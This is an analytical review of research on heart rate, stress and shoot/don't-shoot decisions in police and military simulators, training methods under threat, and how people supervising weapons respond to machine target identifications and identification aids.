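Biggs, Jensen and Kelly (2024), in *Heart rate of fire*, tested what happens when trainers simply add a heart monitor to an existing shooting simulator. They analyzed data from 18 adult volunteers recruited from the community around an Air Force base. Each volunteer held a converted M4 rifle, stood 15 feet from a screen, and went through 32 filmed scenarios averaging about 44 seconds. In 25 of these, the right response was to fire at some point.

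The volunteers' heart rates averaged about 13 bpm above resting and peaked at about 100 bpm. They still shot a harmless person in 74 (18%) of the 410 scenarios that included one. Nearly all of these errors must have occurred at heart rates well below the level at which, according to the chart, complex skills or thinking begin to fail.

Within this low range, a faster heart rate was associated with more false alarms. For each additional percentage point of a person's estimated maximum heart rate, the odds of shooting someone harmless rose by 7%. For people of this age, that is about 43% for every 10 bpm, though the true figure could be from about 5% to 82%. Each additional harmless person on the screen mattered far more, nearly tripling the odds.

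The analysis pooled scenarios from all 18 people, so the link may partly reflect differences between individuals. A generally nervous person, for example, might have had both a higher heart rate and a worse record. The researchers also measured heart rate variability, which tends to fall under stress. Their device calculated it over the last 300 beats, but a typical scenario lasted only about 69 beats. Most of each reading therefore came from earlier scenarios or the pauses between them, so a low value could have been caused by an earlier mistake.

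Variability was about 6% lower in scenarios where nobody should have been shot. The researchers suggest that holding fire may be more stressful than shooting, at least in a simulator. Lower variability was also associated with more false alarms and, when volunteers fired, slightly more lethal hits on hostile figures. This doesn't look like a general loss of skill. People under more stress may have been more willing to fire, though the study did not measure the criterion (c).

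Biggs and colleagues conclude that trainers can't get meaningful readings just by attaching monitors to existing simulators. They recommend designing new scenarios around the measurements and suggest following a person's stress and recovery over a whole session instead of trying to explain a single decision.

### Police officers at higher heart rates

The Canadian knife scenario is a better test of the chart because its 122 officers reached much higher heart rates. While they listened to the dispatcher, their heart rates peaked at an average of 116 bpm, already above the chart's first threshold. Judging by the average and spread, about 60% of them later went above 145 bpm and 8% above 175.

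Baldwin and colleagues found almost no correlation between officers' peak heart rate and their overall performance (r = 0.01). If skill declined past 145 beats per minute, officers with higher peaks should have done worse. With this many officers, a true correlation stronger than about −0.17 is unlikely. A curve that rises and then falls can also produce a correlation near zero, but nearly all of these officers were at or beyond the chart's best level, where performance should only have declined. The study can't rule out a sharp drop above 175, because only about ten officers reached that heart rate.

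The results did not support the chart's claims about vision either. Of the officers, 88% reported at least a little tunnel vision, but those with higher heart rates did not report significantly more such distortions overall. Tunnel vision under stress may well be real, but heart rate was a poor predictor of who experienced it.

An index of activity in the sympathetic nervous system, which prepares the body to fight or flee, predicted performance better than heart rate did. The researchers calculated it from the rhythm of the heartbeat, and officers with higher values performed somewhat worse overall (r = −0.29). Each additional point was also associated with 25% higher odds of shooting the man with the knife. Baldwin and colleagues estimate that the most aroused officer's odds were 5.7 times those of the least aroused, but they appear to have added the 25% increases instead of compounding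 them. Compounding would give a ratio of about 160. An estimate that extreme, based on only 14 errors, mostly shows how little can be learned from the study about officers at either end of the scale.

*Physiological stress differentially impacts cognitive performance during—and memory following—simulated police encounters* (Marlatte, Di Nota and Andersen, 2025) reports the opposite pattern in the 57 officers whose resting heart rates varied so widely. In one scenario, officers found a man holding a knife next to a woman with cut wrists. He had just taken the knife from her, but seven officers shot him. Those seven had lower peak heart rates during the scenario than the others (the correlation between heart rate and making the error was −0.37).

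Marlatte and colleagues suggest that moderate arousal makes officers more alert. However, their results include only eight wrongful shootings across two scenarios, and the decision to shoot may have affected heart rate, not heart rate the decision. The scenario lasted about 40 seconds on average, so an officer who fired early may have ended it before their heart had time to speed up. Officers who made the error had higher heart rates in the debriefing, presumably because they realized what they had done.

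These results don't fit on a single curve. Average peak heart rates were 108 and 115 bpm in Marlatte's two scenarios and about 100 bpm in the Marine Corps simulator, all at or below the chart's best level. By the chart, a faster heart rate should have helped in both studies, but it was associated with fewer wrongful shots in one and more in the other. The people and tasks differed, which is a good reason not to expect one heart-rate threshold to apply to all of them.

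### What high arousal can harm

Stress can still impair performance even if the cut-offs are wrong. *Heart rate variability in police research*, a review that includes 20 studies of stress reactions and performance, concludes that stronger sympathetic activation often goes with poorer performance. Officers also aimed worse under threat in the experiments with a cannon and with an opponent who shot back.

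The evidence on how bodily stress affects movement is weaker. In *The Impact of Acute Stress Physiology on Skilled Motor Performance*, Anderson, Di Nota and colleagues (2019) call the evidence that high stress makes skills deteriorate compelling, but they found few data directly linking officers' physiology to their movements. Much of their explanation of the mechanism comes from animal studies. Stressed rats, for example, reached for food faster but less accurately and needed more attempts to grasp it. That resembles the speed–accuracy trade-off in shooting tasks more than a sudden loss of ability.

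Arousal can also help one skill while harming another. *Differential Effects of Physiological Arousal Following Acute Stress on Police Officer Performance* (Arble, Daugherty and Arnetz, 2019) studied officers in a simulated critical incident. According to *Does Heart Rate Predict Performance?*, a trade-press summary, officers with larger increases in antithrombin, a blood protein that limits clotting, performed better in general but communicated worse verbally. Changes in cortisol were not linked to performance. Well-practiced actions seem to hold up better under stress than those that require complex thinking. An operator who has to question a machine's identification, or explain doubts to a commander, may depend more on complex thinking.

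### The chart as a teaching aid

Trainers who defend the chart see it mainly as a way to teach self-control. Go Flight Medicine's *Combat Stress Response & Tactical Breathing* argues that fighters must know which condition they are in before they can start to control their bodies' reactions. Even if the thresholds are inexact, someone who has heard of tunnel vision may be less alarmed by it and remember to look around.

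Using the chart in training requires that trainees not take its heart rate thresholds literally. An officer who believes that rational thought ends at 175 bpm may panic at a pounding heart or treat it as an excuse. The chart can also mislead trainers. Police Chief Magazine reports that some have officers exercise to raise their pulse before practicing skills, which imitates the heart rate of a dangerous encounter without the fear. The magazine also argues that people often blame stress for failures caused by poor training.

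Vonk defends monitoring more moderately. American Cop describes six years of heart-rate data she collected from recruits and officers in training and on real calls. When physical exertion was not a factor, lower heart rates went with better performance, but high ones did not necessarily mean disaster. She recommends finding each person's best range, which also depends on the complexity of the task. American Cop adds that, according to an Army officer, a US special warfare school has students wear heart monitors throughout its courses.

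### Locking out an operator by pulse

A hypothetical system monitors the pulse of a person supervising a weapon and locks them out above a fixed limit. The table roughly estimates how many people would exceed the chart's three thresholds in different situations, assuming that peak heart rates follow a bell curve. The last two rows come from *Physiological Responses to Organizational Stressors Among Police Managers*, a study of 25 experienced officers in Finland.

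| Situation | Average peak | Above 115 | Above 145 | Above 175 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian officers, knife scenario | 150 bpm | 97% | 60% | 8% |
| Volunteers, Marine Corps simulator | 101 bpm | 11% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| Finnish managers, computer-based task | 85 bpm | 3% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| Finnish managers, told of a denied promotion | 119 bpm | 59% | 9% | 0.2% |

A heart-rate limit of 145 beats per minute would have locked out most of the Canadian officers, good and bad performers about equally often. In the Marine Corps simulator, it would have prevented almost none of the 74 errors. People working at a screen may seldom reach 145, even when they make poor decisions. A limit of 115 would lock out more of them, but it would also lock out many people who had just received bad news about their careers.

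Even if a fast heart rate predicted errors as well as it did in the Marine Corps simulator, a lock-out based on heart rate would block mostly sound decisions. Among scenarios in which volunteers fired, about 25% included a false alarm, meaning that a volunteer shot a harmless person. A heart rate 10 bpm higher would raise that to about 32%, so roughly two in three would still have no false alarm. The full statistical model did better, identifying 43% of the scenarios with a false alarm and wrongly flagging fewer than 5% of the rest. But it also used the number of harmless people present, which the operator is trying to work out, and the number of lethal hits, which is known only after the shooting.

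A system could combine several measures and compare them with each person's own baseline. James, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Testing the impact of physiological stress response on police performance*, did this in a small pilot study with officers in sensor-equipped shirts. The individual profiles alerted the researchers when an officer was becoming stressed, and more stressed officers performed worse. But the researchers failed in their attempt to calm officers during the scenarios. An alert might still be a useful reason to check on an operator or bring in a second one, if there is time.

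A lock-out, like an operator's failure to answer in time, stops an attack that needs the operator's approval, but if the operator only has a veto, the attack goes ahead unless the lock-out is designed to halt the weapon too.

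## Training officers under induced anxiety

Training might help frightened operators make good decisions, whereas locking them out can only prevent bad ones. Dutch researchers tried the most direct kind, in which officers practiced while an opponent shot at them. It protected their aim for at least four months. But when the researchers had officers practice deciding whether to shoot, threat still caused extra wrongful shots.

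### Practicing against an opponent who shoots back

Oudejans gave three one-hour practice sessions to the 17 officers who had shot worse at a live opponent than at cardboard targets. *Facing the fear*, which Oudejans co-wrote, reports that officers who practiced against an opponent firing colored-soap cartridges then shot no worse at a live opponent than at cardboard. Officers who practiced on cardboard targets still did as badly against a live opponent as before. The first group had practiced with both a live opponent and the threat of pain, and either could have helped.

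In a 2011 experiment by Nieuwenhuys and Oudejans with 27 officers, one group practiced against an opponent who shot back and the other practiced without that threat. Before practice, both groups shot less accurately under threat. Afterward, threat no longer reduced the accuracy of the group that had practiced with it, but it reduced the other group's accuracy as much as before. The benefit was still there four months later.

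The officers' eye movements suggest how the practice worked. Before this practice, they looked more at the sources of danger when under threat. After practicing under threat, their gaze was calmer and stayed on the target for longer just before they fired. Nieuwenhuys and Oudejans describe the link between gaze and accuracy as only potential. The groups were also small. Officers faced the same kind of opponent in the later test as in practice, so it's uncertain whether the benefit would carry over to a different danger.

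Practice of this kind aims to help people perform well while anxious, and it does not have to make them less afraid. *Facing the fear* distinguishes it for this reason from treatments that try to reduce anxiety. The review compares the method to vaccination, since moderate stress is meant to prepare a person for greater stress.

### Why practice may help aim more than decisions

Nieuwenhuys, Savelsbergh and Oudejans used the cannon again in *Persistence of threat-induced errors in police officers' shooting decisions* (2015) and found that practice did not remove the effect of threat. Officers still shot more surrendering suspects when the cannon could fire at them (16.51%) than when it could not (9.74%).

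That difference is about 0.32 in z units, slightly more than in the original cannon experiment. Training could cancel it by raising sensitivity (d′) by 0.32, so that officers spare more harmless people without missing more armed ones. It could also cancel it by raising the criterion (c) by the same amount, but then an officer who shoots 97.2% of armed suspects under threat would shoot only 94.4% of them.

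The risk of waiting may explain why decisions are harder to train than aim. Officers give up little when they stop blinking and look at the target, but waiting to see a suspect's hands makes them more likely to be shot first, and practice doesn't remove that risk while the cannon is on. If officers fire early to protect themselves, practice may even make them better at firing early.

The eye-tracking results are consistent with this. Threat disturbed officers' gaze in the marksmanship exercises, so there was a gaze problem for practice to correct. In the original cannon experiment, threat hardly changed where officers looked before they fired. Practice that steadies the gaze would do little for an officer who already looks in the right place but fires before taking in what is there.

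Other research also separates aim from the decision to shoot. *Effects of reinforcement sensitivity, impulsivity, and working memory on shoot/don't shoot performance* (2025) reports that police officers shot more accurately than other people but did not fire fewer wrongful shots. A meta-analysis cited in *Target size, self-efficacy, and stress as determinants of precision* found that pressure reduced shooting accuracy by 14.8% and made decision errors only slightly more likely. Pressure therefore seems to impair aim more than decisions, which seems to leave more room for practice to restore aim.

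Training may still improve decisions under threat, despite these results. The effect of threat may have shrunk a little with practice even though it persisted, and wrongful shots are so rare that the studies could have missed a modest improvement. No soldier or marine shot an unarmed role player after the American close-combat course, which is possible evidence that training helps, but there was no comparison group.

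Teaching officers to hold back could also have drawbacks. *Sitting duck or scaredy cat* starts from the premise that suppressing an intuitive response to danger may affect officers' emotions and effectiveness. Its experiments compared firing at an armed attacker before stepping out of the line of fire with stepping away first and then firing. Officers fired in both cases, so the comparison doesn't address whether they should.

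### Learning to stop

Biggs, Cain and Mitroff (2015) had civilians play a two-hour shooting game before and after three daily one-hour training sessions. One group received inhibition training, in which they practiced withholding responses and stopping ones they had begun. The other group practiced searching for objects on a screen. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Firearm Shooting Errors Could Be Reduced Through Cognitive Training*, people who had trouble inhibiting responses were more likely to shoot simulated civilians, and inhibition training reduced these errors.

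Rovers points out that the experiment included no threat and did not measure how fast people could stop before and after training. It is therefore uncertain whether they became better at stopping. They may instead have become more cautious, which would mean that their criterion for shooting changed and that they might also have shot fewer hostile figures.

Rovers tried to fill both gaps using the task in which an opponent draws a gun or a phone and errors bring a burst of noise. Of the 44 participants, 31 trained with a soccer game. They pressed a key when a ball appeared, but had to stop if it changed color, which happened a quarter of the time. The other 13 saw a stream of numbers and pressed a key for all but a few forbidden ones. The soccer group had to cancel a response they had already started, while the number group only had to avoid starting one. Both groups trained at home for 22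 minutes a day on six days.

After training, participants stopped faster and made fewer errors. Judging by the model's coefficients, stopping took about 26 milliseconds less and the odds of a correct response rose by about a quarter. This reduction in stopping time is more than twice the 10 milliseconds by which loud noise had slowed students in van Peer's experiment. But the two kinds of training did not differ significantly in stopping time (p = 0.54) or accuracy (p = 0.39).

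Both kinds of training may work equally well, or neither may. Everyone took the 560-trial shooting test twice, and that practice alone could have made them better at it. The experiment had no untrained group, so it can't distinguish these possibilities. It was also small. Rovers had wanted at least 54 participants with complete data but kept 37. Noise had not slowed stopping before the training, so there was no effect of threat for the training to remove.

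*When failure is not an option* (Olma, Sutter and Sülzenbrück, 2024) summarizes another experiment, in which experienced police officers did daily exercises for four weeks and then performed better in live-fire drills than a comparison group. The exercises trained attention and visual processing speed as well as inhibition, so the improvement can't be credited to inhibition alone.

### Recognizing a weapon sooner

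Sharp vision covers only a small area, about as wide as a thumb at arm's length. *Improving the Accuracy of Firearm Identification in a Dynamic Use of Force* (Martaindale, 2021) cites measurements in which visual acuity fell to half at 2.5 degrees from the point of sharpest vision and to a quarter at 7.5 degrees. From five meters away, 7.5 degrees is about 66 centimeters, so an officer looking at a suspect's face sees an object near the hip very poorly. Martaindale argues that the brain fills in the missing detail with what the officer expects to see.

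Martaindale's training used deliberate practice, in which a motivated learner repeats a task many times, gets immediate feedback on each attempt, and faces a harder task as they improve. Eighty-seven people took one test before and another after either the training or a control session. After 20 minutes of practice, the trained group made a third as many decision errors as the control group. They were also about 16% faster at finding the object in the suspect's hand and deciding whether it was a gun. Both differences were large, at more than 0.9 standard deviations.

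A change in caution usually improves speed or accuracy at the expense of the other, so it is hard to explain improvement in both that way. The drift-diffusion model predicts both improvements when evidence builds up faster, which it represents as a higher drift rate. Suppose a person makes errors on 11.9% of trials, takes 373 milliseconds to decide and needs another 200 to see and respond. If the drift rate rises enough to cut errors to a third of that level, the decision takes about 283 milliseconds and the total time falls by 16%. The starting figures are invented, but the example shows that one change could account for both results.

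Such an improvement would change d′ much more than the cannon did. Cutting both misses and false alarms from 12% to 4% raises d′ from 2.35 to 3.50. But Martaindale compared trained people with untrained ones and did not vary the threat, so the experiment can't show whether people can still use the skill when frightened. The skill would help an officer who identifies objects slowly, but not one who fires at the first movement, as many of the Dutch officers said they did when the cannon was on.

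Martaindale illustrates the problem with the case of Sean Groubert, a South Carolina state trooper who in 2014 asked a driver for his license and then shot him as he turned back from his car with his wallet. Groubert seems to have reacted to the movement without identifying the object. Mistaking an object for a gun is only one cause of wrongful shootings. Using a newspaper database, Martaindale counted 48 unarmed people killed by police in the United States in 2016, five of them because an officer made that mistake.

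### Watching the hands

Gaze training teaches officers where to look before a weapon is visible. Martaindale describes an experiment in which elite officers looked where a weapon might appear before it came into view, while new officers looked at the person's face or the surroundings. *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force* adds that when elite officers correctly shot an armed suspect, the share of their gaze on the object in the suspect's hand rose from 18% to 71% during the encounter.

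*Shoot or Don't Shoot*, the study of police cadets, tested a course based on this difference. Cadets in the course learned to watch the suspect's hands and hips, keep both eyes open and hold the gun low so that it didn't block their view. A comparison group had 90 minutes of traditional firearms training. The gaze-trained cadets improved more in response speed and in how often they correctly shot armed suspects, while the comparison group improved more in marksmanship.

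A lower criterion for shooting could have produced both of the gaze-trained cadets' gains, and only a test with enough harmless suspects could rule that out. Later tests of the method included too few harmless suspects. Olma and colleagues taught the method to 22 senior officers through video and practical exercises, and gave 23 others conventional training. The gaze-trained officers became faster at responding and at hitting an attacker. Both groups already made almost no wrong decisions, so their decisions could hardly improve.

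*Blended police firearms training improves performance in shoot/don't shoot scenarios* (2024), by the same researchers, repeated the experiment with 52 cadets. The gaze-trained group again became faster. False alarms were too rare to analyze, and the few failures to shoot armed suspects disappeared after training. Each test included only one scored clip in which the cadet should hold fire. Even if none of the 52 cadets shot the harmless person in that clip, the true false-alarm rate could be almost 6%.

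The clips were also easy to judge. Any handgun was clearly visible for the last two seconds, and Olma and colleagues describe the right decision as unambiguous. The training might make officers faster by improving what they see or by making them readier to fire. Greater readiness to fire might cause errors only with less obvious suspects, which this test would miss. The cadets were also in no danger, so the results can't show how they would respond when threatened themselves.

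Officers may need little practice at one part of the method, holding the gun lower. This greatly reduced wrongful shots in Taylor's experiment, and an officer can do it without becoming less frightened or less inclined to shoot.

### Breathing and biofeedback

Breathing exercises are meant to change the body's response to stress. In biofeedback, people watch a measure of their own body, such as heart rate variability, while learning to control it. Liang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *A novel integrated training program for police pistol use*, randomly assigned 80 police cadets to slow breathing, mindfulness training, both or neither. Slow breathing, mindfulness training and the combination all lowered heart rate and raised heart rate variability.

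Peak heart rate did not predict how well the Canadian officers performed, so a lower heart rate is weak evidence of better decisions. Liang and colleagues also measured pistol shooting in static, rapid and tactical tasks, but such scores don't separate d′ from the criterion. *Target size, self-efficacy, and stress as determinants of precision* likewise attributes better marksmanship under pressure to breathing techniques. As with practice under fire, the clearest claims are about aim rather than the decision to shoot.

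The police trainers who played the deep-breathing game improved in d′ without a change in criterion, which is the desired result for training meant to reduce wrongful shots. But they were also practicing the game itself, and that practice alone could have raised d′.

How long these skills last matters as much as whether training produces them. Di Nota, Arpaia and colleagues (2021), in *Testing the Efficacy of a 1-Day Police Decision-Making and Autonomic Modulation Intervention*, list the length of training needed for skills to carry over into police work among the urgent questions for police education. The experiments on inhibition, weapon recognition and gaze tested people only before and after training, so they can show that people learned something but not whether they retained it. The four-month result for aim remains the best evidence of a lasting benefit.

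### What weapon supervisors would need to practice

The best-supported benefit of training under anxiety is better aim, but people who approve or veto machine-identified targets don't aim the weapon. A program copied from police firearms training could therefore spend most of its time on a skill they don't use.

Martaindale's method is easier to adapt. Supervisors could judge images from the sensors they will use, get immediate feedback, and gradually move to less clear images. The images would have to be free of accidental clues like the bullet holes in *How unintentional cues can bias threat assessments*. If all the hostile examples came from one camera or one time of day, supervisors could learn that pattern instead of how to recognize a weapon.

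The program would also have to include armed people who should be spared. Otherwise supervisors might learn to treat any weapon as enough reason to attack. Baldwin and colleagues suggest that police training may teach this rule.

Recognition and caution probably need separate exercises, because they call for different proportions of hostile targets. Learning to recognize hostile targets takes many examples. If only one image in 100 showed one, a supervisor would need to view 5,000 images to see 50, which takes about seven hours at five seconds each. But a supervisor who practices only on sets that are half hostile may learn to require far too little evidence for real use. Drills with many hostile targets could teach recognition, and longer sessions at a realistic rate could then teach how much evidence to require.

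Practice alone may not set the criterion where a commander wants it. In the cannon experiment, practice did not remove the effect of threat, but changing the rewards in the keyboard game moved players' starting points. Supervisors may therefore need explicit rules about how bad each kind of error is, scores that reflect those rules, and assurance that they won't be punished for holding back when the evidence is poor.

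Confirming targets and vetoing them also require different skills. Inhibition training suits people who must confirm a target before an attack, because holding back prevents the attack. A supervisor with a veto has to practice noticing a problem and acting before time runs out, including after a long run of targets that needed no intervention. Stop-signal games train almost the opposite skill, because they teach people to withhold an action.

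Any final test would need far more harmless targets than the one scored clip in the gaze experiments. A supervisor who wrongly approves 2% of attacks on harmless targets has a 36% chance of making no such error in a test with 50 of them. With 500, that chance is practically zero. Testers should report d′ and the criterion separately, use the time limits and pressures of the actual job, and repeat the test some months later, because a high score on the last day of a course shows little about performance over the following year.

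## Cadets who revise a target identification after machine advice

People who check a machine's target identifications can err by following its wrong advice (automation bias) or by rejecting its correct advice (algorithm aversion). The crew of the USS Vincennes made the second error before shooting down an airliner in 1988. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) looked for both errors in cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians of similar age and education. But they were also much better at the task, which makes it harder to tell whether they judged the machine better or needed it less.

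### Friendly or enemy aircraft

In May 2025, 236 cadets looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each was friendly or an enemy. The answer depended on the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice pictures with feedback and no time limit, each cadet judged five easier and five harder pictures, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. The researchers hid parts of the aircraft, and in some of the harder pictures they completely covered one of these features.

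The cadet answered first. An AI system or a human analyst, introduced as a teammate, then usually gave an opinion. The cadet could keep or change the answer. The researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and trained for the task and others as still being tested and trained. The advice was right or wrong at random.

The comparison group came from a 2022 survey in which Horowitz and Kahn gave the same task to 9,000 adults in nine countries (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2024). Kahn and colleagues selected the 702 who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

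| Measure | Cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed answer after advice | 14% | 23% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of all easier trials with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed AI advice when it was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| "Algorithm aversion", share of all easier trials with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The rates of changed answers in the table come from the paper's summary statistics. The paper's text gives lower rates, 6.5% for cadets and 11.6% for the public. In both sets, cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the public.

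By the figures in the text, cadets changed 8.5% of their answers after advice from a source described as well tested and 4.6% after advice from one described as still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference (6.5% and 6.1%). Comparable members of the public responded to neither distinction. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that cadets' trust is well calibrated. Trusting a well-tested adviser more would be sensible if such descriptions were accurate, but in this experiment both kinds of adviser were equally likely to be right.

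### Better judges of the machine, or of aircraft

The public sample scored 52% in practice on a two-choice question, barely better than guessing. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice, but a cadet who has recognized the tail has good reason to refuse it. After adjustment for practice scores, attitudes to AI, knowledge of AI, age and sex, cadets' odds of following wrong advice were still about 60% lower than the public's. But five practice pictures are a very rough measure of skill, so the adjustment probably removed only part of its influence. Skill did matter in the earlier survey of 9,000 adults, where those who got every practice picture wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got every one right.

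Kahn and colleagues suggest that cadets' military and AI training may explain the difference, though they say they can't prove it. Cadets knew more about AI than the public did and were less inclined to think it more accurate than people, but neither knowledge of AI nor attitudes to it predicted who followed wrong advice. The groups also differed in other ways. The cadets all attended one American academy, 72% of them were men, and they answered three years later than the public did.

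In the full survey, Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least AI background changed their answers 20% of the time after AI advice, those in the middle 25%, and those with the most 16%. They conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this. However, they counted every changed answer, including changes from wrong to right, so these rates measure how much people relied on the AI, not how often it misled them. Three quarters of the respondents scored below about 0.31 on the index of AI background, which runs from 0 to 1, so the lower rate among those with the most background depends on relatively few people.

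The similar rates of algorithm aversion, 44% and 45%, are hard to interpret because they seem to include people who were right from the start, agreed with the AI and had nothing to change. The number of trials in the analysis matches the total number of easier trials with AI advice. If half the advice was right, cadets changed a wrong answer to a right one on about 5.6% of these trials and the public on 4.9%, but cadets had fewer wrong answers to correct. If accuracy was the same as in practice, cadets accepted about half of the corrections they needed, while the public accepted perhaps a fifth to a third. These estimates are rough, because a small change in how often the advice was right would change them a lot, but the cadets may have been better than the public at accepting right advice as well as at rejecting wrong advice.

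### Answering before the machine does

The cadets were in no danger, and their mistakes could not kill anyone. They completed a survey of about 12 minutes for a tiny amount of course credit. They also answered before receiving any advice, whereas an operator asked to approve a target usually knows from the start how the machine has identified it. If a warning changes how people interpret what they see, as it seemed to for police officers told to expect a gun, the machine's identification could influence the operator's first look at the target, which it could not do for the cadets.

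Answering before a machine gives its advice does not protect people enough from its influence when they are unsure of what they saw. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed people eight aerial images for 650 milliseconds each. Each image was marked with an enemy or a civilian symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. They could then change their answer and decide whether to fire a missile.

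When the robot disagreed, 135 people in a laboratory reversed their answer 58% of the time, and 423 people online did so 67% of the time. In the laboratory, accuracy fell from 72% before the robot's advice to 54% after it disagreed. Online, it fell from 65% to 41%. By comparison, if advisers contradicted the cadets half the time, the cadets changed their answers in roughly 28% of disagreements.

The cadets could compare features, but these participants had only their memory of a symbol that was no longer visible. Those who switched to the robot's answer had been less confident beforehand than those who kept their own (49 compared with 66 on a 100-point scale). The online participants also thought the robot was better at the task than they were. Following the robot made sense given that belief, but they were wrong to hold the belief without evidence. They were somewhat more willing to change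 from "enemy" to "civilian" than the other way, which Holbrook and colleagues interpret as reluctance to kill even in a simulation.

In both experiments, the advice was no better than a coin toss, and participants received it only ten or twelve times. Real systems are usually right, but a review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made more automation-bias errors with machines that were constantly accurate than with machines whose accuracy varied. The experiment with ten pictures can't show how an officer's vigilance changes after months with a system that has rarely been wrong. It also can't show what people do about a target that the machine fails to flag, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice.

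### How far good advice should move the criterion

Suppose 10% of objects are hostile and a machine is as accurate as the callers in the dispatch example, labeling 90% of hostile objects and 10% of harmless ones as hostile. An object it labels hostile then has a 50% chance of being hostile, the same chance as after a caller's warning.

For a person with a d′ of 2 who considers both errors equally bad, the best c without advice is ln(9)/2, or 1.10. It falls to 0 if the machine flags the object. If the machine labels the object harmless, the odds are 81 to one against a target and the best c rises to 2.20. A person who follows the formula therefore still uses their own judgment, but requires much less evidence when the machine has flagged an object and much more when it hasn't.

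The combination works very well if the person and the machine make their mistakes independently. The table compares a person working alone through 1,000 objects with one who sees only the 180 that the machine labeled hostile (90 are actually hostile and 90 are harmless).

| Situation | Hostile objects approved (of 100) | Harmless objects approved (of 900) |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone, c = 1.10 | 46 | 16 |
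| Person checks labeled objects, independent errors | 76 | 14 |
| Same, but the machine's false alarms also look half hostile to the person | 76 | 45 |
| Same, but they look entirely hostile to the person | 76 | 76 |

In the last two rows, the person uses the same cut-off as before, but the 90 harmless objects that reach them look more hostile, because whatever misled the machine also misleads the person. In the third row, the curve for these objects is one standard deviation closer to the curve for hostile objects, so d′ for them is 1 instead of 2. In the fourth row, d′ is 0, so the person's check adds nothing.

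The calculation fails because multiplying the odds in this way requires the two pieces of evidence to be independent, given what the object really is. Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025) state this assumption in their model of people working with automation, *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*. They argue that a person and a neural network extract different features even from the same picture. That is a fair reason to expect some independence, but it doesn't establish how much.

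A more cautious operator can recover only part of the loss. With a d′ of 1 and even odds, the best cut-off is half a standard deviation higher, and an operator who uses it approves 62 hostile objects and 28 harmless ones. The operator would also have to know about the problem, which ordinary testing might not reveal. The lookalikes are only a tenth of the harmless objects, so a person tested on all kinds of objects could still score a d′ of nearly 2. Testers would have to measure how well people do on the objects that the machine gets wrong.

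### Soldiers with aids that recognize friends

Armies have for decades tested a simpler source of machine advice, the combat-identification aid. It sends a signal from the soldier's rifle, and a device worn by a friendly soldier sends back a coded reply. The aid can identify only friends, because if no reply comes, the target may be an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose device is broken.

Kogler (2003), in *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, tested a simulated identification aid with 12 military police soldiers firing live ammunition on a range. In each trial, ten targets in enemy camouflage and five in friendly camouflage popped up for three to four seconds. The soldier could press a switch on the rifle and hear either "friend" or "unknown". The aid recognized all five friendly targets in one condition, but only three in another, where it reported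 the other two as "unknown". The soldiers knew how reliable the aid was. They wore tinted goggles that let through 75%, 10% or 2% of the light.

With no aid, soldiers shot 83 of 180 friendly targets. They shot 38 with the 60% aid and none with the perfect aid. They missed about one enemy in ten in every condition. Using the aid did not slow them down, because they took 1.9 seconds to query a target but then decided faster.

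| Light reaching the eye | Friends shot, no aid | Friends shot, 60% aid | Friends shot among those the 60% aid missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 33% | 15% | 38% |
| 10% | 37% | 20% | 50% |
| 2% | 68% | 28% | 71% |

The last column assumes that soldiers never shot a friend whom the aid had recognized. The results are consistent with this, since no soldier shot more than two of the five friends in any round with the 60% aid.

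Soldiers shot the friends that the imperfect aid missed only slightly more often than they shot friends when they had no aid, and with 24 such targets at each light level the difference could be chance. This is only weak support for Kogler's conclusion that soldiers in poor light relied too heavily on the aid, although soldiers did say they used their eyes more in good light and the aid more in the dark. Some increase would even be correct, because two in three of all targets were enemies, compared with five in six of those that came back as "unknown". The 60% aid therefore seems to have saved the friends it recognized while doing little extra harm to the rest.

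Laboratory results are less favorable. In Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues' *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* (2001), students searched pictures of terrain for camouflaged soldiers with the help of a detector. According to Kogler's summary, they relied on the detector too heavily more often than too little, even when it was often wrong, and adjusted little to how reliable it was. Kogler's soldiers may have done better because they were experienced, or because an aid that never wrongly identifies someone as a friend is easier to use than one that makes both kinds of error.

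People also find it hard to allow for a fault they know about. In *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification* (Bryant and Smith, 2011), 24 volunteers guarded a checkpoint in a modified video game. Both a rifle-mounted aid and a handheld map showing friendly positions raised hits, lowered false alarms and increased d′. In a second experiment, the map ran ten seconds late and participants shot many more friends, presumably because it showed nobody where a friend was standing. Telling them about the delay made no measurable difference.

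In that second experiment, hits hardly changed, but false alarms rose and the criterion shifted toward shooting. Bryant and Smith report this shift as a rise in c, probably because they left out the minus sign when calculating c.

Motherboard's *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot* reports a related problem from Canadian defense research on automatic target detection. Participants found targets much better with the detector than without it. But when the researchers told them it was biased toward one kind of target, their own identifications shifted toward that kind. This looks like the wrong correction, because if a detector reports soldiers too readily, each report of a soldier deserves less trust. Participants may have taken the bias as a hint about how many soldiers to expect.

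### When there are too many objects to check

An operator who knows roughly how reliable the machine is still needs time to use that knowledge. Kaza and colleagues measured the effect of workload with a simulated radar screen. Participants clicked on moving objects, read details such as speed, altitude and origin, and followed a decision tree to classify each object as hostile or non-hostile. Following the tree correctly would give a hit rate of 87% and a false alarm rate of 4.6%. Each two-minute round contained 6, 9, 12 or 15 objects. When the round ended, the computer classified any remaining objects at random.

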